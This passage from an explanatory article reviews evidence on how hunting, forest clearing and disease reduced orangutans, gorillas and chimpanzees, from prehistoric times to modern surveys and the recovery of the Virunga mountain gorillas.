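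Spehar and colleagues favour a mixed explanation. They argue that earlier ice ages broke up orangutan populations, which recovered when the forest returned. During the last ice age, hunting and forest burning added to the effects of climate, and orangutans disappeared from most of their range. *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies in the tropical Asia-Pacific* (Louys, Corlett and colleagues, 2014) also lists habitat loss, hunting and climate change as causes of the orangutan's decline. The mixed explanation is the most plausible of the three, partly because climate and hunting together predict where orangutans live today better than either does alone. It is also the hardest to test, since almost any order of events would fit it.

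Spehar and colleagues argue that orangutans became scarcer even where they survived. They counted skull and tooth specimens at 14 fossil sites and compared the proportions with the densities of live animals at 13 modern sites.

| Ratio | Fossil sites, by number of specimens | Modern sites, by animals per km² | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans to monkeys | 0.84 | 0.04 | about 21-fold |
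| Orangutans to gibbons | 30.33 | 0.21 | about 144-fold |

The comparison sets fossil counts against densities of live animals, but the number of teeth that end up in a cave depends on which teeth last and what carried them there, as well as on how many animals lived outside. If fossil counts did follow density, and monkeys and gibbons had stayed about as common as before, the two rows would give similar results, but they differ about sevenfold.

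The team also used only fossil sites with more than 20 orangutan specimens to reduce sampling error, but this leaves out places where orangutans were rare. Spehar and colleagues reply to some of these concerns by noting that only the Niah fossil collection came from human hunting, and that bone-collecting porcupines would not explain why orangutans alone became scarcer. The genetic evidence still makes a fall in density likely, but these ratios cannot measure it.

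### What orangutan DNA can date

Geneticists can look for past declines in the DNA of living animals. They estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic variation. It is usually far below the head count, by a factor of three to ten in many vertebrates. The smaller a population is, the more recently any two animals in it are likely to have shared an ancestor, and the less time their DNA has had to diverge. A population that was once large and then shrank carries a mixture of recent and older divergence, along with a shortage of rare variants, which are the first to disappear.

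Goossens, Chikhi and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans*, applied this reasoning to 200 orangutans from forest along the Kinabatangan River in northeastern Borneo. They used dung and hair samples to examine 14 microsatellites, short stretches of repeated DNA whose length mutates often. They estimated that effective size had fallen from about 5,000 to about 30, and concluded that numbers had dropped by more than 95% within recent centuries. Their median estimate for the start of the decline was about 210 years ago. The team had put the probability that it began more than 10,000 years ago at 62% before seeing the data and 1.4% afterwards. They blamed the clearing and breaking up of the forest, where commercial exploitation had begun in 1890 and accelerated from the 1950s.

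In a wider study, *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* (2012), Sharma, Arora and colleagues analysed 126 orang-utans from six sites across Borneo and put the decline earlier. They found a decline at every site and dated it to between 200 and 2,000 years ago, after the first farmers reached Borneo and mostly before commercial logging. The declines were more recent at Kinabatangan and at Tuanan, in central Borneo, than at most other sites.

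*Reconstructing the Demographic History of Orang-utans using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Nater, Greminger and colleagues, 2015) reports much older declines. The team wrote 12 possible histories of the orangutan, simulated the DNA that each would produce, and kept the simulations that most resembled DNA from wild-born animals. In the best-fitting history, the effective size of the population north of Lake Toba on Sumatra fell from about 38,300 to 3,300 around 24,000 years ago, and the population south of the lake also crashed. Borneo's orangutans had gone through a bottleneck beginning about 135,000 years ago, which the team attributed to a dry glacial climate. Adding a recent decline on Borneo did not improve the fit.

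These results look contradictory, especially as Goossens was an author of all three studies. Part of the difference comes from converting generations into years:

years = number of generations × years per generation

Goossens and colleagues assumed eight years per generation, the age at which females at Kinabatangan first breed. Their median of 210 years is therefore about 26 generations. Field studies suggest that 25 years per generation is more realistic. At that length, 26 generations would be about 660 years, and the decline would have started well before commercial logging. Sharma and colleagues calculated dates for their own sites using both generation lengths. The median dates ranged from 358 to 1,499 years ago with the shorter generation, and from 1,188 to 4,685 years ago with the longer one.

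The estimated date also depends on how many genetic markers are used. When Sharma and colleagues reanalysed one of the Kinabatangan populations with 12 microsatellites instead of 14, the range of possible dates widened and older dates became more likely. The assumed mutation rate of the microsatellites also affects the date.

Population structure can look like a decline in genetic data even when the population never shrank. Animals from one valley tend to be close relatives, so many of their family lines meet within a few generations, while the rest meet much further back, through ancestors who came from elsewhere. A single population that had shrunk recently would leave a similar pattern. When Sharma and colleagues checked for this by pooling animals from different sites, the estimated decline became smaller but did not disappear. Nater and colleagues built ten separate populations into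 their models, which fitted the data far better than models with one population per island.

Finally, the methods that Goossens and Sharma used assume a single change in population size. If a population shrank twice, they may give a date between the two declines. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of African elephants, which declined about 4,000 years ago and again through poaching in the 1970s. The genetic estimate put the decline at about 2,500 years ago. The Bornean date could likewise be an average of declines caused by ancient hunting, early farming and modern deforestation. Sharma and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence that the first farmers did much damage to orangutan habitat.

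The Sumatran date is uncertain for another reason. Nater and colleagues suggest that hunting by early colonists caused the decline, because Sumatra's mountains kept much of the island wet during the ice age and its orangutans show no sign of earlier glacial bottlenecks. But the central estimate for the decline, 24,000 years ago, is near the start of the coldest, driest part of the last ice age. It is also about 12,000 years before weapons for hunting in the canopy became widespread in the region, and earlier than the first signs of substantial burning on Sumatra, which date from 11,000 or possibly 18,000 years ago. Hunting fits better if the decline came several thousand years after the central estimate. The team's broader dating, to the late Pleistocene or early Holocene, allows for this.

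### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Gorilla DNA also shows both old and recent declines. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* covers the longest period, using 53 gorilla genomes. Effective population size was about 40,000 a million years ago and fell continuously from about 200,000 years ago, most steeply in eastern gorillas. The method compares the two copies of the genome an animal inherits from its parents. It cannot resolve the last few thousand years, so it cannot detect any effect of farmers.

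Even the older part of the curve is uncertain. Earlier analyses suggested that western gorillas increased in number about 40,000 years ago, but the newer one found little or no increase. *Discovery of gorilla MHC-C expressing C1 ligand for KIR* cites studies that found western lowland gorillas declined fourfold between 30,000 and 50,000 years ago. Because studies disagree about the direction of the change, nobody can yet match it to hunting or climate.

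The Cross River gorilla is the best case for recent centuries. In *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*, Thalmann, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) compared DNA from 14 museum specimens about a century old with DNA from 71 living animals. They estimated that the subspecies' effective population size fell about 60-fold, to 271, starting about 320 years ago, and they attributed the fall to growing human pressure. The fall could plausibly have started anywhere from 200 to 2,825 years ago.

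That range partly reflects how the team set up its model, which allowed the decline to begin only between 10 and 316 generations ago, or about 200 to 6,300 years, and so could not have produced an Ice Age date. The museum specimens had slightly more genetic variation than the living gorillas, as expected after a recent loss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century due to extinction* reports that Grauer's gorillas, by contrast, increased in number between 7,500 and 2,500 years ago, while forest was spreading in central Africa, and then lost much of their genetic diversity within the last hundred years. Foragers had long lived in central Africa by the time of the increase, so whatever hunting they did, it did not stop this population from growing when its habitat grew.

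The genetic results for chimpanzees and bonobos are less informative because neither links a decline to the arrival of people. The chimpanzee bottlenecks that Thalmann and colleagues mention accompanied the splitting of the subspecies, roughly half a million years ago. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* reports bottlenecks in bonobos too, and gives them a long-term effective population size of 11,900 to 23,800.

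| Population | Estimated fall in effective size | Estimated start | Suggested cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans at Kinabatangan, Borneo | more than 95% | about 210 years ago | Deforestation | Goossens and colleagues |
| Orangutans at sites across Borneo | 35- to 111-fold | 200–2,000 years ago | Early farming, perhaps with other causes | Sharma and colleagues |
| Orangutans on Sumatra, north of Lake Toba | 38,300 to 3,300 | about 24,000 years ago | Hunting | Nater and colleagues |
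| Orangutans on Borneo as a whole | 17,000 to 2,600 | about 135,000 years ago | Glacial climate | Nater and colleagues |
| Cross River gorillas | about 60-fold | about 320 years ago | Human pressure | Thalmann and colleagues |

### Few people, but skilled hunters

Orangutans survived on Borneo but disappeared from most of Southeast Asia, most likely because few people lived in Borneo's interior. Nater and colleagues suggest that much of the island stayed thinly settled because it was so large and unproductive. Iron tools, which people needed to clear forest on a large scale, spread inland only between about 1,000 and 500 years ago. In the Kelabit Highlands of north-central Borneo, people were clearing some land and growing sago palms 3,000 years ago, but began large-scale clearing for rice only about 450 years ago.

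Low human density did not protect orangutans everywhere. Spehar and colleagues point out that orangutans are now missing from some Bornean forests that look suitable for them, and that nomadic hunter-gatherers such as the Punan ranged through these forests in recent centuries. The nomads followed game wherever it went, while settled rice farmers such as the Dayak hunted less, and mostly around their fields. Spehar and colleagues conclude that the nomads, though few, probably harmed orangutans more than the farmers did.

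In a hypothetical case, ten hunters who each kill one orangutan every five years together kill two a year. A village of a hundred farmers that kills one a year does half as much damage, as long as it leaves most of the forest standing.

Past hunting may explain why some forests have no orangutans, but the evidence is suggestive. Conservationists have released captive orangutans into some of these forests, and at one site between 27% and 90% of them survived for three years. Some of the forests can evidently feed orangutans for a while, which makes hunting a more likely reason for their absence. But three years is a short part of an orangutan's life, and survival alone does not show that a population could sustain itself. Nomads and farmers also lived in different places, and if nomads tended to live in forests with less fruit, orangutans may always have been scarcer there.

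Fear of other people probably protected orangutans in some forests too. Headhunting made travel through parts of Borneo dangerous. When colonial governments suppressed it, local people could enter those forests more safely and hunt there. Guns became easier to get at about the same time.

People lived in African rainforest at least 150,000 years ago and were probably eating orangutans on Borneo tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed there, so the premise that apes lasted in forests people did not use is wrong as it stands. Apes survived where people were few, had limited weapons and tools, or put their effort into something other than hunting apes. These conditions protected orangutans in the interior of Borneo until recent centuries, but not across most of their former range.

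## How clearing, hunting and disease reduced the apes

Over the past two centuries, guns, roads and plantations have reached many of the forests where apes had survived earlier hunting. Researchers can measure the declines that followed more directly than prehistoric ones because they have surveyed some forests more than once, though the estimates still have wide margins of error. Many of the losses happened in forests that nobody cleared, so habitat loss alone can't explain them.

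### How researchers measure a decline

Researchers can estimate how fast apes are declining without knowing how many there are. A head count depends on how long nests last, but if nests rot at the same speed during both surveys of a forest, that figure cancels out:

apes now ÷ apes before = nests per km now ÷ nests per km before

If a team finds two nests per kilometre in one survey and one per kilometre 20 years later, the forest has lost about half its apes, an average decline of about 3.4% a year.

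The method fails if the climate grows wetter in the meantime, because nests then rot sooner. Surveyors also have to walk long distances because apes are sparse. Most survey lines cross no nests while a few cross many, so a short survey can easily miss a group.

Researchers use density models to estimate how many apes live in unsurveyed forests. These models relate nest counts at surveyed sites to conditions such as tree height and distance to a road, then predict ape density wherever those conditions are known. Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018), in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, did this with counts from 59 sites in five countries, which took 61,000 person-days of fieldwork between 2003 and 2013. Their estimate of about 361,900 western lowland gorillas replaced earlier estimates of 150,000 to 250,000, and was higher because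 it included animals living between the surveyed sites.

### Declines in Africa

Western lowland gorillas fell from about 449,300 in 2005 to 361,900 in 2013, by Strindberg and colleagues' estimate. That is a loss of 19.4%, or about 2.7% a year. At a constant rate of decline,

years to halve = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − annual rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A decline of 2.7% a year therefore halves a population in about 25 years.

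The 95% confidence intervals for the first and second totals overlap slightly, at 424,244 to 595,564 and 302,973 to 460,093. The teams also surveyed most sites only once, so the researchers had to use the model to separate change over time from differences between places. They found no statistically significant change for the central chimpanzee, which lives in almost the same forests. They still thought it unlikely that chimpanzee numbers had stayed the same, and their estimate of 128,760 has a wide interval of 114,208 to 317,039.

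The western chimpanzee's decline looks steeper but is less certain. Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared pairs of nest surveys made at 20 sites between 1990 and 2014. Two ways of calculating the overall trend gave falls of 77.1% and 82.9% over the 24 years, which they combined into an estimate of 80.2%. The 95% limits on the annual rate ranged from almost no decline to a 35% decline.

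The limits are so far apart because the sites fared very differently. Fourteen of the 20 are in Côte d'Ivoire, where people cleared much of the forest to grow coffee, cocoa and oil palm. Marahoué National Park had an estimated 1,407 chimpanzees in 1990 and has since lost them all. But about 17,700 of the roughly 25,000 chimpanzees at the 20 sites live in the Fouta Djallon region of Guinea, where the team found no significant trend. The collapse in Côte d'Ivoire is therefore much better established than the 80% figure for the whole subspecies.

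The earlier estimate of about 35,000 western chimpanzees came from surveys of only about 40% of their range, and Kühl and colleagues described it as a minimum. The later estimate of 52,800, given in *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, therefore does not mean that the population recovered.

War made Grauer's gorilla especially hard to count. Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016), in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, planned to search 120 randomly chosen squares of forest, each five kilometres across, but because of insecurity their teams could search only 40. They added records from ranger patrols and community guards, then used an occupancy model, which estimates where animals live while allowing for signs that searchers miss. They estimated that the chance of detecting gorillas in a suitable place was only 11%.

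The team estimated that 3,800 Grauer's gorillas remained (95% limits 1,280 to 9,050), down from 16,900 in the mid-1990s. In 2021 Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues raised the estimate to 6,800 in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, after surveys of the Oku forests. Gorilla numbers there had stayed fairly stable for 20 years, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) in *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*. Evidence of decline is stronger for the lowland part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, where teams surveyed the same sectors with the same method in 1994 and two decades later. The estimated number of gorillas fell by 87%.

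There is no trend estimate of this kind for bonobos. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of infections that pass from people to wild apes, notes that even the size of their population is uncertain. A status report for CITES, the convention on international wildlife trade, lists bonobos among the apes under combined pressure from habitat loss, poaching and disease, but that does not show how fast they are declining.

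### Borneo and Sumatra since the nineteenth century

In *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018) estimate that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. They combined field surveys with a density model and satellite records of land use. Logging, deforestation or industrial plantations affected half the population during those years. The latest estimate for the whole island is about 134,000 orangutans, so the number lost was close to or greater than the number that remain.

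Orangutan numbers fell fastest where people cleared the land, but most of the orangutans that disappeared had lived in forest that was still standing, either selectively logged or primary (largely undisturbed by people). This can happen when far more orangutans live in standing forest. In a made-up example, 900 of 1,000 orangutans disappear from forest that people clear, and 5,000 of 20,000 disappear from standing forest. The standing forest loses a much smaller share of its orangutans, but over five times as many animals.

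Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that something besides land-use change was killing orangutans, and note that it fits other studies that report hunting as a major cause. Their figure is a difference between model predictions, so it can't show how each animal died. Studies cited in *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* also report that in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, conflict with people and the resulting killings increase close to forest newly converted to industrial agriculture. Clearing may therefore contribute to the deaths of orangutans in nearby forest that is still standing.

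Older records suggest the decline began well before 1999. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 orangutans on Borneo in 1855 without much difficulty. Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, gathered data on 77 expeditions from hunters' accounts, museum catalogues and a questionnaire to modern researchers. They left out badly degraded forests and divided the number of orangutans each expedition met or shot by its length in days.

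Among expeditions that met at least one orangutan, the expected encounter rate fell from 0.51 a day in 1850 (95% interval 0.23 to 1.13) to 0.08 a day in 2005 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.12). This is a drop from about one orangutan every two days to about one every 13 days.

Part of this sixfold fall comes from a change in method, because modern surveyors often look for nests rather than animals. In nine recent surveys whose teams searched quietly for orangutans, the average encounter rate was 0.18 a day, which reduces the fall to about threefold. Orangutans may also have become warier, and encounter rates may not be proportional to density. The records are therefore good evidence that orangutans declined, but not of the size of the decline.

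Meijaard and colleagues think hunting is the best explanation, partly because the decline seems to have begun long before large-scale deforestation in the 1960s and 1970s. But they had few records from 1900 to 1960, which weakens this argument, and their statistical model assumes a constant percentage decline, so it would show an early fall even if most of the loss came late. A survey they cite supports the hunting explanation more directly, since the best predictor of orangutan density there was the distance to the nearest village known to hunt them.

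On Sumatra, the Tapanuli orangutan lost most of its range before industrial clearing began. For *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* (2021), Meijaard, Ni'matullah and colleagues searched old books, newspapers, journals and museum records for mentions of orangutans south of Lake Toba. They mapped the species' range at about 40,800 square kilometres for the 1890s and 21,300 for the 1940s. It now occupies 1,023 square kilometres, or 2.5% of its 1890s range.

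The exact percentage is doubtful. Some records are hearsay, and nobody has tested the few surviving specimens to confirm the species. The historical maps also cover whole watersheds, which probably makes the old range look larger than the area the animals used.

The old records nevertheless place orangutans in lowland swamp, dry lowland forest and hills, so the Tapanuli orangutan is probably not a mountain specialist. A refugee species is one that people have confined to part of its former habitat, and the Tapanuli orangutan fits that description better than the mountain gorilla does.

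Many of the lost populations disappeared while large forests still stood. Small farms and grassland had broken up parts of the forest, and Meijaard and colleagues think hunters then killed off the isolated groups. They found no account of people in this area hunting and eating orangutans, so they infer the hunting from practices elsewhere on Sumatra and on Borneo. Batang Toru may have remained a refuge because hunters found its rugged hills hard to reach.

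| Population | Period | Estimated change | Main uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 2005–2013 | down 19.4% | The intervals for the two totals overlap slightly | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Central chimpanzee | 2005–2013 | no significant change | The interval around the total is very wide | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Western chimpanzee | 1990–2014 | down 80.2% | Annual decline could be anywhere from almost nil to 35% | Kühl and colleagues |
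| Grauer's gorilla | mid-1990s to 2011–2015 | down 77%, later revised to about 60% | War kept teams out of much of the range | Plumptre and colleagues |
| Bornean orangutan | 1999–2015 | down by more than 100,000 | The loss is a difference between model predictions | Voigt and colleagues |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 1890s to present | range down 97.5% | Some old records are hearsay | Meijaard and colleagues |

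### Cleared forest, logged forest and empty forest

*Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* reports that Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, including 98,730 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat, roughly the area of South Korea. More habitat may be lost, because most of the orangutan's range lies outside protected areas. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* estimates that orangutans would lose about 49% of their range if people cleared every part of it that is neither protected nor set aside for logging.

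Selective logging does much less damage than clearing, because it leaves most of the trees. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* reports a 2002 estimate of about 4,500 orangutans in one group of commercial forest reserves in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo.

In Africa, logging affects chimpanzees and gorillas differently. Chimpanzees depend on fruiting trees and usually nest high in the canopy. Strindberg and colleagues cite evidence that they are much scarcer in logged forest than in unlogged forest, even where nobody hunts. Gorillas can do well on the herbs that grow where trees have been felled. Loggers can also kill chimpanzees indirectly by driving one community into the territory of another, which may attack it.

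Logging roads also bring in hunters. Where there were no wildlife guards, Strindberg and colleagues' model predicted 55% more gorilla nests 25 kilometres from a road than half a kilometre from one. Where there were guards, gorillas were more common near roads, probably because herbs grow well along the edges. The model predicted 52% fewer nests in unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road than in guarded forest beside a road.

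Governments and logging companies may post guards where many gorillas remain, so guards may not account for the whole difference. But roadside clearing removes the same trees with or without guards, so if clearing were the main problem, gorillas would be scarce beside guarded roads too. The pattern suggests that hunting is the main problem. Guards cover less than a quarter of the range.

Mining camps had a similar effect in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the Congolese civil war that began in 1996, armed groups took control of many small mines deep in the forest. Miners and fighters far from any village hunted to feed themselves, and a gorilla provided a lot of meat. Gorillas travel on the ground in groups and leave clear trails, and the leading male often stays to defend the others. If hunters kill him, the group may break up, and another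 male may kill the infants.

Strindberg and colleagues cite surveys in the country that found an 87% fall in the density of Grauer's gorillas but only a 22% fall for eastern chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend heavily on trees, so clearing would probably have reduced their numbers more than this. The difference makes more sense if shooting caused most of the decline, because chimpanzees are harder to track than gorillas and scatter more easily.

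An "empty forest" is a common name for a forest that has kept its trees but lost its large animals. In 2003 the ecologist Hjalmar Kühl met chimpanzees deep in the Republic of the Congo that came closer to look at him, apparently because they had never seen a person. Kühl now finds such encounters almost impossible at most field sites, according to Scientific American's *Great Apes' Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss*. Roads, villages, mines and pipelines have opened up the forest, and the apes have learned to avoid people or have disappeared.

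In an Africa-wide assessment of 156 sites with apes and 134 without, Kühl and colleagues found that human activity was a better guide to ape numbers than forest cover. Their model included rainfall, altitude, the area of intact habitat, national income, corruption and local food taboos. It also included the human footprint, an index that combines population density, roads, buildings and light at night. The human footprint had the strongest negative association with ape numbers of these factors, even inside large areas of intact forest.

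This is the best evidence that human presence, rather than forest loss alone, determines where African apes live today. It does not show what killed the apes, because hunters, settlers and human infections can all arrive by the same road. Some apes in Uganda, Rwanda and Guinea live close to many people, so people do not always drive them out.

On a smaller scale, chimpanzees in western Tanzania also declined faster than their habitat. In the Greater Mahale Ecosystem, their numbers fell by an average of 2.41% a year, while forest shrank by 1.36% a year and woodland by 0.32%, according to *Spatio-temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem*. If chimpanzees had declined only in proportion to their habitat, they would have lost no more than 1.36% a year. Poaching, disease or the breaking up of the remaining habitat could account for the rest.

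### Ebola and human infections

Disease can kill most of the apes in a forest that people have neither cleared nor hunted. In 2001 and 2002, researchers identified 377 gorillas at a swampy clearing in Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of the Congo, where the law restricted hunting and deforestation. Ebola reached the population in 2004, and about 95% of the gorillas died, according to *How Ebola Impacts Genetics of Western Lowland Gorilla Populations*.

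*Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of a Mortality Event* describes many mass deaths of apes in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo over roughly two decades, most of them without a definite diagnosis. Ebola is the most likely cause, because the deaths were fast and widespread and occurred mainly where many apes lived close together. Remote forests with many apes are good refuges from people, but these outbreaks suggest that apes there are especially exposed to epidemics.

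In Strindberg and colleagues' model, gorilla density was about 75% lower in areas with a suspected Ebola outbreak in the previous 20 years. These areas make up about 8% of the gorillas' range. Ebola had hit large populations before the surveys began, so the later decline of 2.7% a year probably does not include those deaths.

An ape population that has lost 95% of its members must grow twentyfold to recover, which takes about 101 years at 3% a year. Strindberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 75 to 131 years without poaching. They found no significant recovery in the affected areas, perhaps because poaching limited growth or because growth was too slow for their model to detect.

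Other infections come from people. *A review of Gabonese gorillas and their pathogens* lists human respiratory viruses among the threats to wild apes, along with Ebola and anthrax. A virus that gives a tourist a cold can be fatal to a gorilla or chimpanzee. Researchers and tour guides get closer to apes than almost anyone else, so they can infect the animals they want to protect.

### Why a small offtake is enough

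Ape populations recover slowly because apes breed slowly. Gorillas usually go four to five years between births when the infant survives, and chimpanzees five to six. Orangutans go six to nine years between births.

Suppose a population of 1,000 orangutans includes 300 adult females, each of which gives birth every seven and a half years. Together they produce 40 infants a year. If 25 orangutans of all ages die naturally each year, the population grows by 15, or 1.5%. In this illustrative case, just 16 extra deaths a year would make the population shrink.

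Offtake is the share of a population that people kill or capture in a year. If growth and offtake stay constant, then

population after *t* years = 1,000 × (1 + growth − offtake)^*t*

If a population of 1,000 apes would grow by 1.5% a year without hunting, and hunters take 3% a year, it shrinks by 1.5% a year. It falls to about 860 after ten years and to 500 after about 46.

| Offtake per year | Net change per year | Result |
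|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5% | Doubles in about 139 years |
| 1.5% | none | Stays the same |
| 2% | −0.5% | Halves in about 138 years |
| 3% | −1.5% | Halves in about 46 years |
| 5% | −3.5% | Halves in about 19 years |

The table assumes that hunters kill fewer orangutans as the animals become scarcer. If they instead keep killing 30 a year, they kill a growing share of the population each year. The population is then nearly wiped out after 46 years, rather than halved.

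Computer simulations suggest that the real limit is lower than the table implies. In their study of the Tapanuli orangutan, Meijaard and colleagues describe simulations of populations of 250 Bornean orangutans in which an extra 1%, 2% or 3% of animals died each year, with 500 runs for each rate. In the best habitat, an extra 1% reduced the population without wiping it out, but higher rates were unsustainable. In poorer habitat, even 1% led to extinction.

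The table assumes a maximum growth rate of 1.5% a year, so it understates the effect of hunting on populations that grow more slowly. In a poor forest, where the population might grow by only 0.5% a year, hunting that removes 1% of the apes each year would cause a decline. Small populations can also shrink by chance, for example after a run of male births. Females rarely move far from where they were born, so few arrive to replace those that hunters kill.

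For the Tapanuli orangutan, 1% of the population a year is about seven animals. Two captured infants were discovered in the first half of 2020 alone, and people can seldom take an infant without killing its mother. Growing at 1.5% a year, the species would need nearly six years to replace the about 58 animals that Cyclone Senyar killed, even if people killed none in that time.

### Why people killed apes

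People kill orangutans partly because the apes sometimes raid crops and frighten them, but also for other reasons. *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013) examined these motives using interviews from 476 villages in Kalimantan in 2008 and 2009. Of the 4,839 people who answered whether they had ever killed an orangutan, 97% said they had not. The team analysed the answers of 143 people who had killed at least one, could reliably identify the species and gave a reason.

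| Main reason given | People | Orangutans killed |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 80 | 146 |
| Fear or self-defence | 22 | 29 |
| Crop raiding | 12 | 25 |
| Accident while hunting other animals | 7 | 14 |
| Traditional medicine | 5 | 24 |
| Capture of young | 5 | 6 |
| Sport | 4 | 9 |
| Other trade in animals or meat | 3 | 66 |
| Interference with forestry | 3 | 3 |
| Payment or coercion | 2 | 6 |

Conflict, which here includes killing for pay, accounted for 63 of the 328 orangutans killed, or 19%. Three people killed 66 orangutans for trade, so a few people strongly affect the totals. The team left out one man who reported killing 100 for medicine. Killing orangutans is illegal, so some people probably hid what they had done or gave a more acceptable reason.

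Davis and colleagues estimated from these answers that people in Kalimantan had killed between 44,170 and 66,570 orangutans over the respondents' hunting lifetimes. They give two different breakdowns of the total, but in both, most killings were unrelated to conflict. An earlier analysis of the same interviews estimated that people killed an average of 1,950 to 3,100 orangutans a year, and 750 to 1,800 in the year before the survey.

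Even the highest of these figures, 3,100 a year, is only about half the loss on Borneo, where the population fell by more than 100,000 in 16 years, or over 6,000 a year. Deaths would have been higher still, because births would have replaced some of the dead. The interviews covered only Kalimantan, and the estimate counted only killings by men. People may also have under-reported, the density model may have overstated the loss, or many orangutans may have died because their forest could no longer feed them. Hunting was probably a major cause of the decline, but it may not have been the only one.

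Few of these deaths came from competition for the apes' food, so competitive exclusion can't explain most of the decline. Farmers who shot crop raiders were protecting food that people had planted, and villagers did not kill orangutans to get their figs. At Fongoli, however, people and chimpanzees do compete for wild fruit.

Most causes of the apes' decline do not require anyone to want them gone. A planter may never see the orangutans whose forest the plantation replaces, and a tourist who gives gorillas a cold may have come to admire them. Someone who hunts orangutans for food would be better off if there were more of them. Davis and colleagues estimated that people in Kalimantan killed only about one orangutan per village every 1.3 to 5 years. Few villagers would notice the effect of so little hunting, but the orangutan's range there includes about 4,000 villages.

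## Survival under human protection

Apes can survive in a forest that nobody wants, but once people come for the land or the animals, it matters whether someone defends the forest. Maiko National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, covers more than 10,000 square kilometres of mostly remote forest. Armed groups and miners operate in much of its centre, and poachers killed at least two gorillas in the park in 2025, according to *Gorilla Journal 71* (2025), the magazine of the German gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe.

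The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes have only about 450 square kilometres of habitat, surrounded by up to 820 people per square kilometre. Yet their number has more than doubled since 1981. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) investigates the causes of this growth, which neglect can't explain.

### Counting the mountain gorillas

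The Virunga population fell during the 1970s because people destroyed habitat and poachers killed gorillas, some in snares set for antelope and some while taking infants to sell. Robbins and colleagues give a low point of about 250 gorillas in 1981, while NRDC's *Against All Odds, Mountain Gorilla Numbers Are on the Rise* gives 242 for that year.

Later Virunga figures come from *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys* (Hickey, Granjon and colleagues, 2019). Scientific American reports the two earlier counts for Bwindi, the other forest where mountain gorillas live, and UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports the two later ones.

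| Forest | Year | Gorillas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virungas | 1971 | 275 | Robbins and colleagues |
| Virungas | 1981 | 254 | Robbins and colleagues |
| Virungas | 1989 | 320 | Robbins and colleagues |
| Virungas | 2003 | 380 | Robbins and colleagues |
| Virungas | 2010 | 480 | Hickey and colleagues |
| Virungas | 2015–2016 | at least 604 | Hickey and colleagues |
| Bwindi | 1997 | 300 | Scientific American |
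| Bwindi | 2006 | 340 | Scientific American |
| Bwindi | 2011 | 400 | UC Davis |
| Bwindi | 2018 | at least 459 | UC Davis |

For the latest Virunga census, teams walked through the forest on set compass bearings. When they found fresh signs of gorillas, they followed the trail to three recent nest sites and collected dung, which they used to identify by DNA the animals that had slept there. They then added to the count the gorillas that park staff and researchers already monitored every day.

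The teams swept the forest twice, which makes it possible to estimate how many gorillas they missed. They found 130 unmonitored gorillas in 2015 and 134 in 2016. Together these were 186 different animals, so 78 must have turned up in both sweeps. The second sweep therefore found 78 of the 130 gorillas already known from the first, or 60%. If it found the same share of all unmonitored gorillas, then

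unmonitored gorillas ≈ 130 × 134 ÷ 78 ≈ 223

Adding the 418 monitored gorillas gives a total of about 641. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* cites the published estimate of 639 to 669.

The long rise is too large for better counting to explain, but the changes from one census to the next are less certain. Search effort in the Virungas nearly doubled between 2010 and 2016. At Bwindi, nobody can reliably compare the 2018 count with earlier ones because the method changed, according to The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*. The teams found only 14 of Bwindi's 33 groups that were not used to people in both sweeps.

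### Guards and veterinarians

Gorillas naturally fear people. Staff can habituate a group by approaching it repeatedly without doing harm, until the animals behave normally with people nearby. Ranger patrols and law enforcement benefit every gorilla in the Virungas. Each habituated group also has its own team of guards all day, and veterinarians treat its members for life-threatening injuries and illnesses. Robbins and colleagues call this additional care "extreme" conservation, and compared how groups with and without it grew from 1967 to 2008.

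The habituated groups grew from 30 gorillas to 339 in that time, partly because staff habituated another 122 animals along the way. To remove this effect, the team worked forward month by month:

gorillas this month = gorillas last month × (1 + monthly growth) + arrivals − departures

They then found the growth rate that would produce the number of gorillas at the end of the period. Habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, enough to double their number in about 17 years. Unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year, which would halve their number in about a century. Habituated gorillas did better in all five intervals between censuses.

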